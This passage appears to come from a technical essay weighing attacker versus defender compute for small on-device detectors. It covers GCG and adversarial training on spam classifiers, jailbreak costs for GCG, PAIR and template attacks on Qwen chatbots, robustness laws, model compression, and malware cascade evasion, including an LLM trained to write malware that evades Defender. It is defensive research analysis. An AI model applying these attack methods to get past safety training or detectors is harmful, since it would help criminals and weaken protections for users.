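The chart doesn't give the slopes as numbers, so this example assumes *s* = 0.8. If the defender uses ten times as much training compute, the attacker needs 10^0.8 ≈ 6.3 times as much compute to keep a 2% success rate. If the defender uses a hundred times as much, the attacker needs about 40 times as much. To make the attacker need ten times as much, the defender would have to use about 18 times the training compute. If both sides use ten times as much, the attacker therefore succeeds more than 2% of the time. This is the best support so far for the claim that attackers gain when everybody has more compute. The slopes were even worse for the defender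 against attacks that differed from those in training.

But the defender uses *D* once, while attackers use *A* for every message. Suppose a defender has used 10¹⁷ FLOPs on adversarial training and attackers need 10¹⁴ per message. The defender then raises its total to 10¹⁸, an extra 9 × 10¹⁷. With *s* = 0.8, the attackers' requirement rises to 6.3 × 10¹⁴, an extra 5.3 × 10¹⁴ per message. After about 1,700 messages, the attackers' extra compute exceeds the defender's. A large mail provider would soon receive that many messages if attackers prepared them this way. At the chart's 2% success rate, attackers also have to prepare about 50 messages for each one that gets through.

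Gleave said that defenders had to use "orders of magnitude more compute" than attackers, and called this a big problem. The comparison is between a whole training run and an attack on one message, so it overstates the problem for any defender whose model faces many attacks. Attackers could use less compute by reusing one string in thousands of messages, but a filter can block a repeated string. Howe and colleagues instead optimised a new string for each message.

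At the rental price assumed earlier for mail filters, an attack that uses a millionth of the pretraining compute costs about 0.03 cents against the 124-million-parameter model and 3 cents against the largest. Adversarial training that uses 0.001% of the pretraining compute costs about 0.3 cents and 30 cents, respectively. Someone sending a hundred phishing emails to one company would hardly notice the cost of the attack. A bulk spammer would, because even 0.03 cents per message comes to about $300 per million messages, several times the $80 or less that spammers paid to send that many.

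### Why larger models might favour the defender

Larger models had higher lines on the chart, meaning a larger *k*. Some of this follows from how compute scales with model size. GCG and adversarial training both run the model at every step, so each step takes ten times as much compute for a model ten times the size. If the larger model needed the same number of steps on both sides, *A* and *D* would both rise tenfold. A defender who moved to the larger model would then keep pace with the attacker, instead of falling behind as on a line with a slope of 0.8, and would pull ahead if the larger model were also more robust.

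Howe and colleagues found that, after adversarial training, larger models were harder to attack even when they measured attack compute as a fraction of pretraining compute, which cancels out the extra compute each step takes on a larger model. They conclude that, if the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will take more compute than defending it.

Canale's estimate gives a rough idea of how quickly this could happen. Against a model ten times as large, 128 steps of GCG take ten times as much compute, while the training needed to resist them takes only four times as much. For a defender who keeps moving to larger models, this implies that *A* grows roughly as *D* to the power of 1.7. Statistical uncertainty in the estimate puts the exponent between about 1.3 and 2.4, though the uneven training schedules could mean the true value is lower. The data also cover only models of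 up to 2.6 billion parameters and use a 10% success rate, whereas the chart uses 2%.

Gleave was less hopeful in 2024, arguing that bigger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable targets, so the balance between attackers and defenders stays about the same. This is a reasonable worry about chatbots, which can do more harm as they become more capable. It applies less to spam filters, because the reward for fooling one depends on whose mailboxes it protects.

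A bigger difficulty is that *D* leaves out the compute needed to pretrain and run the larger model. Defenders can often download a pretrained model, but they still have to run it. A mail provider can limit the compute this takes with a cascade, but a detector confined to a phone has to stay small. Its developer can still do more adversarial training, but this only moves the detector along a single trend line. In the example above, each tenfold increase in training along that line forces the attacker to use 6.3 times as much compute, and the experiments don't show how far the trend continues. Letting a small model reason for longer before it answers might also help, but Howe and colleagues did not test that.

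### How far the result applies to real filters

White-box access makes the attacker in this experiment unusually strong. With 128 candidates at each of 128 steps, GCG tests over 16,000 versions of one message. Even RandomToken tries up to 1,280 guesses per message, and an attacker without a copy of the filter would have to send each one as a test email. The result therefore applies more to detectors that attackers can extract from their own phones than to Gmail.

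The measure of success is also broader than a spammer's goal. It counts any message whose label the attack changes, such as the paper's example of a legitimate automated notice with gibberish added. Making such a notice look like spam might be useful for sabotage, but it wouldn't help a spammer sell anything. The classifiers also used only the text, while a mail provider considers the sender's record and the links as well.

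Howe and colleagues tested whether a language model could detect gibberish in attacked messages by calculating how improbable the text was. They used 21 messages that they had attacked with BEAST. The attack raised the average improbability of only 9 of them, and the peak improbability of only 2. Ordinary messages varied so much in improbability that any threshold would have missed many attacks or flagged many harmless messages. The researchers concluded that the check might be useful alongside other defenses but not by itself.

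The paper measured the compute used by only one defense, adversarial training against GCG. This defense takes a lot of compute because the defender has to run a slow attack on hundreds of messages in every round. The paper notes that faster methods, which search for weaknesses in the model's internal representations instead of looking for actual words, might change the slopes in the defender's favour. Better attacks could change them in the attacker's favour.

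### What attacks on chatbots cost

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured compute in a similar way for jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to answer requests it would normally refuse. They added up the FLOPs used by the target model, any model that helps write the attack, and a judge model that checks whether each answer is harmful. Besides GCG, they tested PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, and JailBroken, which picks from ready-made templates such as a role-play or a request in code. The table shows the average compute, in trillions of FLOPs, needed to reach a 50% success rate against three sizes of Qwen2.5.

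| Parameters in the target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

GCG used 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest. The largest model is about 15 times the size, so most of the increase comes from each step needing more compute. Templates used only 2.8 times as much, and within ten attempts they still worked 94% of the time on the largest model, against 99% on the smallest. The totals include the judge's compute, which doesn't depend on the target's size. This makes the totals for low-compute attacks grow more slowly, but it doesn't affect the success rates. An attacker who can use templates has little reason to use GCG, so a chart based on GCG alone can make larger models look safer than they are. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks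 in Large Language Models* likewise found that attacks which rewrite prompts used compute more efficiently than those based on mathematical optimisation. It also found that success rose with compute and then levelled off.

Training made as much difference as size. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared four versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, taken from successive stages of its training. Templates needed 9.2 trillion FLOPs to reach 50% success against the first version, 52.4 trillion against the second and 25.7 trillion against the last, so the training after the second version made the model easier to break while improving it in other ways. In another pair of models, extra safety training raised GCG's success within ten steps from 36% to 67%, although it gave some protection against PAIR.

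An attack's success also depends on how capable the attacker's model is. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A small defensive model will usually be the less capable of the two, since criminals can rent much stronger models. But the targets in the study were chatbots, and a spam filter that only outputs a label gives an attacker less to respond to.

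An attacker can also save compute by preparing the attack on a smaller model than the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG strings on one model and then tried them on Qwen3-8B, a chatbot with 8 billion parameters, where they worked 15% of the time. The success rate rose quickly with more compute at first, then stopped rising. The first model had 0.5 billion parameters according to the results section but 8 billion according to the methods section, so it is unclear how much compute this saved. If the smaller figure is right, each step took roughly a sixteenth of the compute it would have taken on the target. Such transfer weakens the case for large models, which rests partly on attackers needing the compute to run them. A 15% success rate would be ample for a spammer, though spam classifiers may not share weaknesses to the same extent.

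FLOPs can also be a misleading measure of how hard an attack is to carry out. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) calculated that, against a model with 8 billion parameters, one GCG step uses about 87 times as much compute as generating another answer to the same prompt. Since chatbots answer somewhat at random, asking again is often the attack that uses the fewest FLOPs, though it wouldn't work on a classifier that gives the same message the same score every time. But asking again requires more queries, and He, Wen and colleagues (2026) object in *Fair ASR* that a total in FLOPs doesn't show how many an attack needs. Each query risks hitting a rate limit, setting off abuse detection or losing the account.

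The spam experiment has no such penalty, so the attacker loses only compute when an attempt fails. A real spammer may also lose a domain and a sending address.

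## How robust a small or compressed model can be

In the spam experiments by Howe and colleagues, the advantage goes to defenders who can keep moving to larger models, which a detector confined to a phone cannot do. There is also a mathematical reason to suspect that small models are easier to fool. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that a model needs many more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly, so that small changes in input cause only small changes in output, than to fit it at all.

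### The law of robustness

A model is smooth if a small change to its input never changes its output much. The usual measure of its sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of the change in output to the change in input:

Lip(*f*) = max |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| / ‖*x* − *x*′‖

Suppose a spam filter represents each message as a list of numbers, and a message's spam score has to fall by 1 before it passes as legitimate. If the filter's Lipschitz constant is *L*, the attacker has to move the message by a distance of at least 1/*L*. A low constant therefore guarantees some robustness. A high constant means a small change has a large effect somewhere, though perhaps not on any message an attacker would want to send.

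Take *n* training examples, each described by *d* numbers, with labels that are partly random. Some users report legitimate newsletters as spam, for example. The noise level σ² is the average squared error that even the best possible predictor would make on such labels. A model can only get below it on the training data by memorising some of the mistakes. If a model with *p* parameters gets below it by a margin ε, then, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

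Lip(*f*) ≥ (ε/σ) · √(*nd*/*p*)

With *p* = *nd*, the square root √(*nd*/*p*) is 1. With *p* = *nd*/100, it is 10, so the lowest possible sensitivity is ten times as high, and the largest change the model is guaranteed to withstand is at most a tenth as large. For a model with only *n* parameters, about the minimum for fitting *n* examples, the lower bound on sensitivity is √*d* times as high as for a model with *nd* parameters.

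The theorem assumes that the model's output varies smoothly with its parameters and that no parameter is extremely large. It also assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. This holds, for example, for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and for mixtures of such distributions.

The proof gives each of *n* examples a random label of +1 or −1 and bounds the chance that a model can fit them all. Because of isoperimetry, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant *L* can't often be near both +1 and −1, and the rarer of the two values has a probability of at most about exp(−*d*/*L*²). The chance that the function fits all *n* labels is then at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²). A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly e*ᵖ* distinguishable functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most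 about exp(*p* − *nd*/*L*²), which is tiny unless *L*² is at least about *nd*/*p*.

Bubeck and Sellke also showed that the bound is nearly the best possible, by constructing a smooth function that fits all the examples with *n*(*d* + 1) parameters. But ordinary training may not find such a function. In *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, Peter (2026) cites a proof that one simple type of network stays non-robust no matter how many parameters it has. Peter also extended the law to data with more extreme values than isoperimetry allows. The extension holds at full strength if a measure of the model's size is at most 61 times the number of examples, a condition that small detectors easily meet.

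### What the theorem leaves open

The law applies only to models that memorise noise, and many detectors are too small to do so. Peter shows that getting below the noise level by a margin ε takes about *n*ε² parameters, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Suppose a mail provider trains a filter with 10 million parameters on 10 billion labelled messages. Getting below the noise level by 0.1 would take about 100 million parameters. The filter is too small to memorise enough mistaken labels to do that, so the law doesn't imply that it must be sensitive. The law also doesn't apply to a larger model if its developer stops training when its error reaches the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point to experiments in which stopping early helped.

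The size of *d* is also hard to determine. A picture may have 784 pixels, but most combinations of pixel values look like static, and real pictures vary in far fewer ways. Bubeck and Sellke applied their law to a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. They assumed 15 to 150 effective dimensions, which gives a requirement of 1 to 10 million parameters. In an earlier experiment on these digits, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The prediction is roughly right, though they call the comparison "highly speculative".

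"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" bases its prediction for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, on a guess that the effective dimension is about a hundredth of the 200,000 numbers in each picture. It concludes that robust models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the largest models trained for robustness at the time had up to a billion. But the paper also cites an estimate of about 40 effective dimensions, which would lower the requirement to 14 million × 40 = 560 million parameters, and the largest existing models would already have met it. Nobody has a reliable figure for the effective dimension of email or phone calls, so developers can't yet use the law to work out how big a scam detector has to be.

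Isoperimetry may not hold for such data either. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption, which removes the factor *d* from the bound and leaves √(*n*/*p*) for arbitrary data of limited range. A model with as many parameters as examples then has a minimum sensitivity of about 1 instead of √*d*.

A Lipschitz constant describes the worst point anywhere, but an attacker has to start from a particular malicious message. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore studied the average distance from an input to the nearest one that the model labels differently. They proved a similar law, in which the largest possible average distance is proportional to √(*p*/*nd*) when *d* is large. A model with a hundredth of the parameters therefore has a limit a tenth as high. In their experiments on small pictures, the average distance grew with network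 width and then levelled off. Some of these networks classified only about half of new pictures correctly, so they are a poor guide to how a working detector would behave.

All these results concern how closely a model fits its training data. A defender needs accuracy on new items that someone has altered, and Bubeck and Sellke call the link between the two a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves one part of that link. A model that memorises noise and is smooth enough must do worse on new attacked examples than on attacked training examples. A developer who checks such a model's robustness only on the training data will therefore overestimate it.

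### Image models under attack

Most experiments on model size and robustness use CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. A white-box attacker is allowed to change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3%, a change people often can't see. The standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that accuracy under adversarial attacks rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. They trained 320 models of 36 to 266 million parameters and found that the best accuracy grew in proportion to training compute raised to the power of 0.01. At that rate, ten times as much compute would raise accuracy from 60% to 61.4% (10^0.01 ≈ 1.023). The real trend may be somewhat better, because they could not reproduce the strongest published results. One recipe with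 a published accuracy of 63.58% reached only 59.92% when they trained it.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated the effects of model size and training data. If *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training pictures, the model's error score under attack roughly follows

error = *A*/*Nᵅ* + *B*/*Dᵝ* + *E*

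The first two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, but *E* remains. From this they predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, roughly a billion times what their best model used.

The ceiling is partly due to a flaw in the test. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best model, and many no longer matched their labels. A horse, for example, might now look more like another animal. The team estimated that people would score about 90% on the full test too, though three researchers are a very small sample. A picture whose content has changed in this way would be useless to most attackers, just as a scammer gains nothing from altering an email so much that it no longer asks for money.

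The same experiments are more encouraging for defenders with little compute available per decision. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a model of 79 million parameters that reached 71.59% accuracy under attack, compared with 70.69% for the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and used the same amount of training compute. The smaller model also classified 93.11% of unaltered pictures correctly and used less than a third of the compute per picture. The earlier model was too large for the amount of data its developers had used. According to the formula, halving a model from its most efficient size takes only about 10% more training compute, because extra data make up for the missing parameters. The developer uses that extra compute only once, and the smaller model needs half as much compute for every decision.

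More training data cannot make up for a smaller model when *A*/*Nᵅ* + *E* alone exceeds the error that the defender can accept. The best model was still large, with over 316 million parameters. Its accuracy was 93.68% on unaltered pictures and 73.71% under attack.

That record has hardly moved since, and the public leaderboard RobustBench still ranked it first in April 2026. A method called MeanSparse, which adds an extra operation to the same trained model, scored 75.28% on AutoAttack but only 73.10% when the attack accounted for that operation. The few higher results outside the leaderboard are around 75%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, went through RobustBench's 98 entries for this test and found none published after 2024. The lack of newer entries is weak evidence of a hard limit, because researchers may have lost interest in such small images.

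Bunzel mainly studied how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose. The table shows averages for models on the leaderboard, in percent. The last column gives the loss in percentage points compared with the same design with ordinary training, for the models where Bunzel found an exact match.

| Pictures | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
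| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100, a hundred classes | 66.6 | 32.1 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 |

Accuracy losses of this size would make most detectors unusable, because nearly everything they judge is harmless. If a mail filter with a false positive rate of 0.8% misjudged one more harmless message in a hundred, its false alarms would more than double. A detector might lose less accuracy because it has only two classes to tell apart. Still, a small model with little accuracy to spare is a poor candidate for heavy adversarial training.

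Model size seems to matter more when attacks aren't optimised against the model. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 image models under random noise, masks, altered objects and changes of style. A tenfold increase in model size cut the attack success rate by 13.4% on average, and a tenfold increase in training data cut it by 3.2%. Some models trained on carefully chosen images still did better than others trained on far larger datasets.

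### Pruning, quantization and distillation

A developer can compress a large model for a phone by pruning, quantization or distillation. Pruning removes parameters that seem to matter little, quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, and distillation trains a small model to copy the large one's outputs. Developers hope the small model keeps the large one's robustness, in which case the law of robustness would hardly matter.

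Bubeck and Sellke proved that distilling a larger network into a small one can improve the law's bound for the small one only by a logarithmic factor in the larger network's size, so the larger network would have to be exponentially large to make a real difference. This result, too, is about models that memorise noise, and a distilled model could avoid doing so. It learns from the large model's outputs, which will contain fewer mistakes than the original data if the large model has not memorised the mistaken labels.

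Pruning is more promising in theory. *No Free Prune* (2024) proves a version of the law that replaces *p* with an effective parameter count, which is the number of remaining parameters plus the information that the pattern of deletions carries about the training data. If a developer deletes parameters before training, the pattern carries no such information, so the effective count is just the number of remaining parameters. If the developer trains the full network first and uses the result to choose what to delete, the pattern stores some of what the network learned, which raises the effective count. In the paper's experiments, networks pruned after training had more capacity than equally small ones pruned beforehand. A phone can therefore run a pruned model that is somewhat better than expected for its size, but somebody has to train the full-sized model first.

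The version of the law by von Berg and colleagues can also be applied to quantization. A network with *P* parameters of *b* bits each has at most 2^(*bP*) possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number, about 0.69*bP*, replaces *p* in their law. Going from 16 bits to 4 divides this logarithm by four, which halves the limit on the average distance that an attacker has to move an input. Deleting three quarters of the parameters would lower the limit by the same amount. But a network far below its limit may not lose any robustness.

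The fairest comparison for a phone is between models that take up the same memory. A phone with 6 gigabytes free cannot hold a model of 7 billion parameters at 16 bits per parameter, which needs 14 gigabytes, but it can hold the model at 4 bits, which needs 3.5 gigabytes. At 16 bits, 3.5 gigabytes would hold only 1.75 billion parameters. The two 3.5-gigabyte models have the same number of possible settings, so by that measure they have the same limit and quantization is no disadvantage. The larger model may well be better at its ordinary work.

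### Small language models

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) describes a test of four chatbots with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, mostly quantized to 4 bits, on a OnePlus phone with about 6 gigabytes available. The researchers entered harmful requests by hand, and all four models remained vulnerable. They took this as evidence that the weakness comes from the small models themselves, not from slow hardware. The test doesn't separate the effect of quantization from that of size, and many jailbreaks also work on larger chatbots.

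Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 and found that GCG succeeded within ten attempts 99% of the time against the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 81% against the 3-billion model and 73% against the 7-billion model. PAIR, which rewrites prompts, succeeded 99%, 97% and 97% of the time, so model size hardly affected whether it eventually worked.

Training also affected robustness. In the series of 8-billion-parameter models described earlier, templates succeeded 50% of the time against the second version and 90% against the last. Between those versions, training first taught the model which of two answers people prefer, then rewarded it for answers that a program could check. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the preference data covered too few attacks and that the all-or-nothing rewards made well-judged refusals a lower priority.

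Robustness also varied with the kind of request. Breaking a safety-trained 4-billion-parameter model took about five times as much compute for some categories of harm as for others, and the researchers think uneven training data are a likely reason. If they are right, this is encouraging for small detectors, because the developer of a scam detector can use the whole training budget on scams, while a chatbot has to handle requests on every subject. But a detector that only outputs a label may fail in different ways from a chatbot.

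### Thinking time

A small model can also use more compute by reasoning in writing before it answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (OpenAI, January 2025) reported that this often lowered attack success in OpenAI's reasoning models. In one kind of test, the attacker added text to an arithmetic problem to make the model give a particular wrong answer. The attack worked less often as the model used more compute, and for many attacks the success rate fell close to zero. The models had no adversarial training against these attacks.

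The method failed on some harmful requests. When the rules left room for interpretation, an attacker could find a wording that seemed permissible, and thinking for longer did not change the model's verdict. Many scams are ambiguous in this way. An email from a new supplier asking for payment may be genuine, and the model can't tell by rereading it. The researchers also found that attackers could get the model to think less or to spend its effort on useless reasoning.

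In a July 2025 reply, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues confirmed that smaller, openly available models could also benefit from more inference-time compute. But they found that longer reasoning made models less robust when the attacker could see the reasoning, because each extra step is another chance for harmful text or a secret to appear. If each step had a hypothetical 0.1% chance of containing something the attacker wants, the attacker would have about a 10% chance of getting it in 100 steps and a 63% chance in 1,000.

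This problem is less serious for a detector, because its reasoning about a scam rarely contains anything worth stealing. The reasoning can still help an attacker who runs a copy of the detector on a phone. If the attacker reads that a message was flagged because of its deadline, they will remove the deadline. A mail provider can hide the reasoning from attackers by keeping it on its own servers.

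Latency is usually the bigger obstacle. By the earlier rule of 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, a model with 1 billion parameters uses 10¹² FLOPs to read a 500-token message. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning adds 2 × 10¹², for a total equal to what a model with 3 billion parameters would use just to read the message. A model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another. At 20 tokens a second, an assumed speed for a phone, the reasoning would take 50 seconds. That may be acceptable during a long phone call, but it is too slow for a card payment. A defender with a cascade can reserve reasoning for doubtful items, although attackers who can make items look doubtful could slow the whole system down.

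### Does robustness get cheaper as fast as ability?

All these limits apply to the models and hardware of a particular year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI in September 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a verdict that costs $1.69 today would cost one cent in two years. Reading a million emails with a 72-billion-parameter model cost $100 in the earlier example. A model of equal ability would do it for about $8 after one year and 60 cents after two.

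Benchmark scores measure ordinary ability. The little evidence on robustness suggests that the compute needed for a given level of it falls more slowly than the price of a given benchmark score. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the robustness of the previous year's best image model with 70% less compute per image, a roughly threefold saving, and 20% less training compute. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Epoch AI measures prices, which also fall when hardware gets cheaper. But the lack of progress on CIFAR-10 since 2024 gives no sign that robustness is catching up.

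Language models show a similar difference between attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B, from the generation after Qwen2.5. Within ten attempts, GCG, the attack that uses the most compute, succeeded against it 36% of the time, half its rate against the larger, older Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. Templates succeeded 86% of the time, down from 94%, and PAIR 98%, up from 97%. If these two models are typical, the compute a model needs to resist attacks that use little compute is hardly falling.

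Attackers also benefit when compute gets cheaper. Suppose both sides keep their spending constant while compute becomes 13 times cheaper, and the defender uses the extra compute only for more adversarial training of the same small model. With the slope of 0.8 assumed earlier for the spam classifiers, an attack would need 13^0.8 ≈ 7.8 times as much compute, but the attacker could buy 13 times as much. A defender who could also move to a larger model might do better.

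A phone benefits from only part of the fall in prices. When developers get the same ability from fewer parameters, the phone can run a better detector in the same memory. Cheaper computing in data centres helps only if the detector is allowed to send the message there.

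## Malware detection on the user's computer

Antivirus software on a laptop can usually send a suspicious file to a data centre for closer analysis, which a detector confined to a phone often cannot do. But it has to judge most files immediately, on the laptop itself, because programs open files constantly and the user has to wait while the software checks each one.

Signature matching takes very little compute, less than the other checks. It compares the file with signatures, which are patterns that identify known malware, such as a hash of the whole file or a distinctive stretch of its code. It rarely flags a harmless file, but the malware's author can change the file so that it no longer matches. A small machine-learning model on the computer therefore scores files that match no signature. If the score is inconclusive, the security software queries larger models in the cloud. Once a program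 is running, behaviour monitoring tracks what it does and can stop it if, for example, it starts encrypting the user's documents.

The antivirus software built into Windows works this way. The table combines times from Microsoft's documentation and from its *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018).

| Layer | What it examines | Time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Models on the computer | The file and a brief simulation of running it | Milliseconds |
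| Cloud models, description only | A summary of the file, plus what other computers have reported about it | A fraction of a second |
| Cloud models, whole file | The full contents, while the computer holds the file | Seconds |
| Sandbox | What the file does when it runs on an isolated machine | Minutes |

Behaviour monitoring starts after these checks. When a running program does something suspicious, the software sends a record of the behaviour to the cloud. Microsoft says a verdict comes back within milliseconds.

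The models on the computer can be very small. In February 2018, a Microsoft model made of 20 decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions, caught a new version of Emotet, a program that steals banking details. Microsoft's software simulated running the file, and the trees classified the sequence of instructions. The software then sent a summary to the cloud, where at least nine of about 30 models agreed that the file was malware. The attackers tried to infect over a thousand computers in half an hour, and Microsoft reports that its software protected all of them. The case shows that a model needing perhaps a few hundred comparisons can recognise malware it has never seen, although companies naturally publicise their successes.

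Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) says the software queries the cloud only in "relatively rare cases". By 2018 these cases still produced billions of queries a day from hundreds of millions of users, or very roughly ten per computer. Only about one query in a thousand led to a block, for a total of millions of blocks a day, so nearly all the files that the local software could not clear were apparently harmless.

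### The arithmetic of a cascade

Suppose that checking a file on the computer costs *c*₁, analysing it in the cloud costs *c*₂, and the local software passes on a share *r* of all files. The average cost per file is then

*c*₁ + *r* · *c*₂

If a local check takes 10⁷ FLOPs, cloud analysis takes 10¹², and the computer sends one file in a thousand to the cloud, the average is 10⁷ + 10⁹ ≈ 10⁹ FLOPs per file. This is about a thousandth of the compute needed to analyse every file in the cloud.

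The saving limits how much malware the cascade can catch. Let *m* be the share of malicious files that the local software releases without asking the cloud, and *d* the share of the remaining malicious files that the cloud models catch. The cascade then catches

(1 − *m*) · *d*

of all malicious files, which cannot exceed 1 − *m* however good the cloud models are. If *m* is 5% and *d* is 90%, it catches 85.5%, and perfect cloud models would raise this to 95%. But suppose an attacker adapts malware to the local model and so raises *m* to 60%. Even perfect cloud models would then catch only 40%.

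A defender can reduce *m* by sending more files to the cloud. In this example, sending one file in a hundred instead of one in a thousand would raise the average cost about tenfold and make the user wait for ten times as many files. Behaviour monitoring can also catch some released malware after it starts, so the limit of 1 − *m* applies only to detection before launch. If monitoring stopped half of the 60% that got through, 30% would escape both checks. Stopping malware after it starts is less useful, though, if it has already copied the user's passwords.

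### The Bad Rabbit outbreak

A cascade can also fail when the local software does query the cloud, as Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes. On 24 October 2017, a user in St Petersburg downloaded what looked like an update to Flash, a browser add-on. It was Bad Rabbit, a new piece of ransomware (malware that demands payment to restore the victim's files). The local software flagged the file as suspicious and queried the cloud. Models given only a summary of the file did not reach the confidence needed to block it, so the computer kept it from running and uploaded a copy. Within seconds, a neural network put the probability of malware at 81.6%. Microsoft's default threshold for blocking was 90%, to limit false positives, so the file was allowed to run.

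Microsoft's systems then ran the file in a sandbox. A neural network used the record of the file's behaviour to raise the probability that it was malware to 90.7%, just over the threshold. At 11:31 the software blocked the file for the tenth person who downloaded it, after the first nine had become victims.

The extra minutes helped because running the file produced new evidence of what it did to a computer. A larger model might not have predicted this from the file alone. Microsoft also lets organisations lower the probability threshold for blocking files or give the cloud more time, and it says that a stricter setting could have protected the first victim. Stricter settings would also cause more false alarms on legitimate programs.

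Once the sandbox had identified a file as malware, the cloud service could block further copies by their hash. One slow analysis could therefore protect every other customer, much as Cloudflare's language models improve later decisions by labelling a few emails. But any change to a file changes its hash, so an attacker can avoid hash matching by sending each victim a slightly different file. The models then have to recognise every version from its other features.

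### Private trials

Anyone can install an antivirus product, disconnect the computer from the internet and test malware against the local models. If the product flags a file, the attacker can change it and try again without the vendor finding out. Microsoft says attackers can do this "all day long". To test the cloud models, however, they have to contact Microsoft's servers, which gives the company a chance to react. The premise that attackers can learn what gets through therefore holds much better for the local part of a cascade than for the rest.

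A local model can also help attackers fool the larger model behind it. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) tested this with 19 pairs of image models. The attacker had white-box access to the small model and could send the large one up to 4,000 queries per picture. As in the robustness tests described earlier, the attacker could change each pixel by about 3%. The table shows the results for one large model on CIFAR-10 pictures.

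| Model in the attacker's hands | Average queries to the large model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,047 | 28% |
| New model of the same design, trained from scratch | 864 | 82% |
| Smaller model distilled from the large one | 752 | 85% |
| Small model of another design, trained separately | 656 | 87% |
| Pruned copy | 15 | 100% |
| Quantized copy | 14 | 100% |

The paper reports that vulnerability increases by up to 100-fold. This makes quantization less attractive than it looks when judged only by whether the small model stays robust. A quantized copy may lose little robustness, but it has nearly the same weak points as the original, so an attacker can find them privately in the copy and then needs only a few queries to exploit them in the original. Training a separate small model reveals much less about the original, but takes more compute and often produces a less accurate model.

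Two commercial services gave opposite results. Amazon's SageMaker Edge produced device models that worked identically to the server models, and attacks succeeded nearly every time with fewer than 20 queries. With Google's AutoML, the device model did not help the query-based attack. The attacker needed about 3,200 queries either way and succeeded 20% of the time with the device model and 23% without it. Hong and colleagues had to use a weakened attack because they could not directly calculate how the device model responded to small changes, so a more determined attacker might do better.

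Developers can reduce the problem by training the small model further so that it responds to changes differently from the large one. In the experiments, attacks prepared on such a model typically carried over to the large one 50–80% less often. The extra training uses compute once, before release, and does not increase the compute needed for each decision.

These figures come from images, where an attacker can alter every pixel a little. Altering a program is harder because the altered program still has to run. Microsoft's cloud models also use reports from other computers, which the local software doesn't contain. A file may look suspicious simply because no other customer has opened it.

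### Evasion tests on commercial products

In 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber reported a single modification that got close to 90% of 384 malicious files past Cylance, an antivirus product built around a machine-learning model. Once the researchers had found the modification, each additional evasion took almost no extra work, and little of the process required much compute.

Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8 percent* reports a later test in which Kyle Avery of the security company Outflank trained an open language model, Qwen 2.5, to write malware that evades Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, the version for organisations. The malware succeeded about 8% of the time. The work took about three months, and training cost $1,500 to $1,600. At the rental price assumed earlier for mail filters, $1,600 buys about 10²¹ FLOPs. Three months of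 an expert's time would normally cost far more than that, so cheaper compute would have saved little on the first version. But the trained model can keep producing malware, which spreads the cost of both labour and compute over many attacks.

An 8% success rate is high if the defender never sees the failed attempts. Assuming that attempts succeed independently, an attacker would need 12 or 13 on average to get one success, and 28 would give a 90% chance of at least one (1 − 0.92²⁸ ≈ 0.90). The attacker could then send out only the version that worked. If each attempt had to go through the defender's servers, the defender could use the 27 or so failures to learn what the attacker was working on and as training examples. Microsoft was already updating most of its cloud models daily in 2018, so a version that worked one day might fail the next.

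### Hiding the local model

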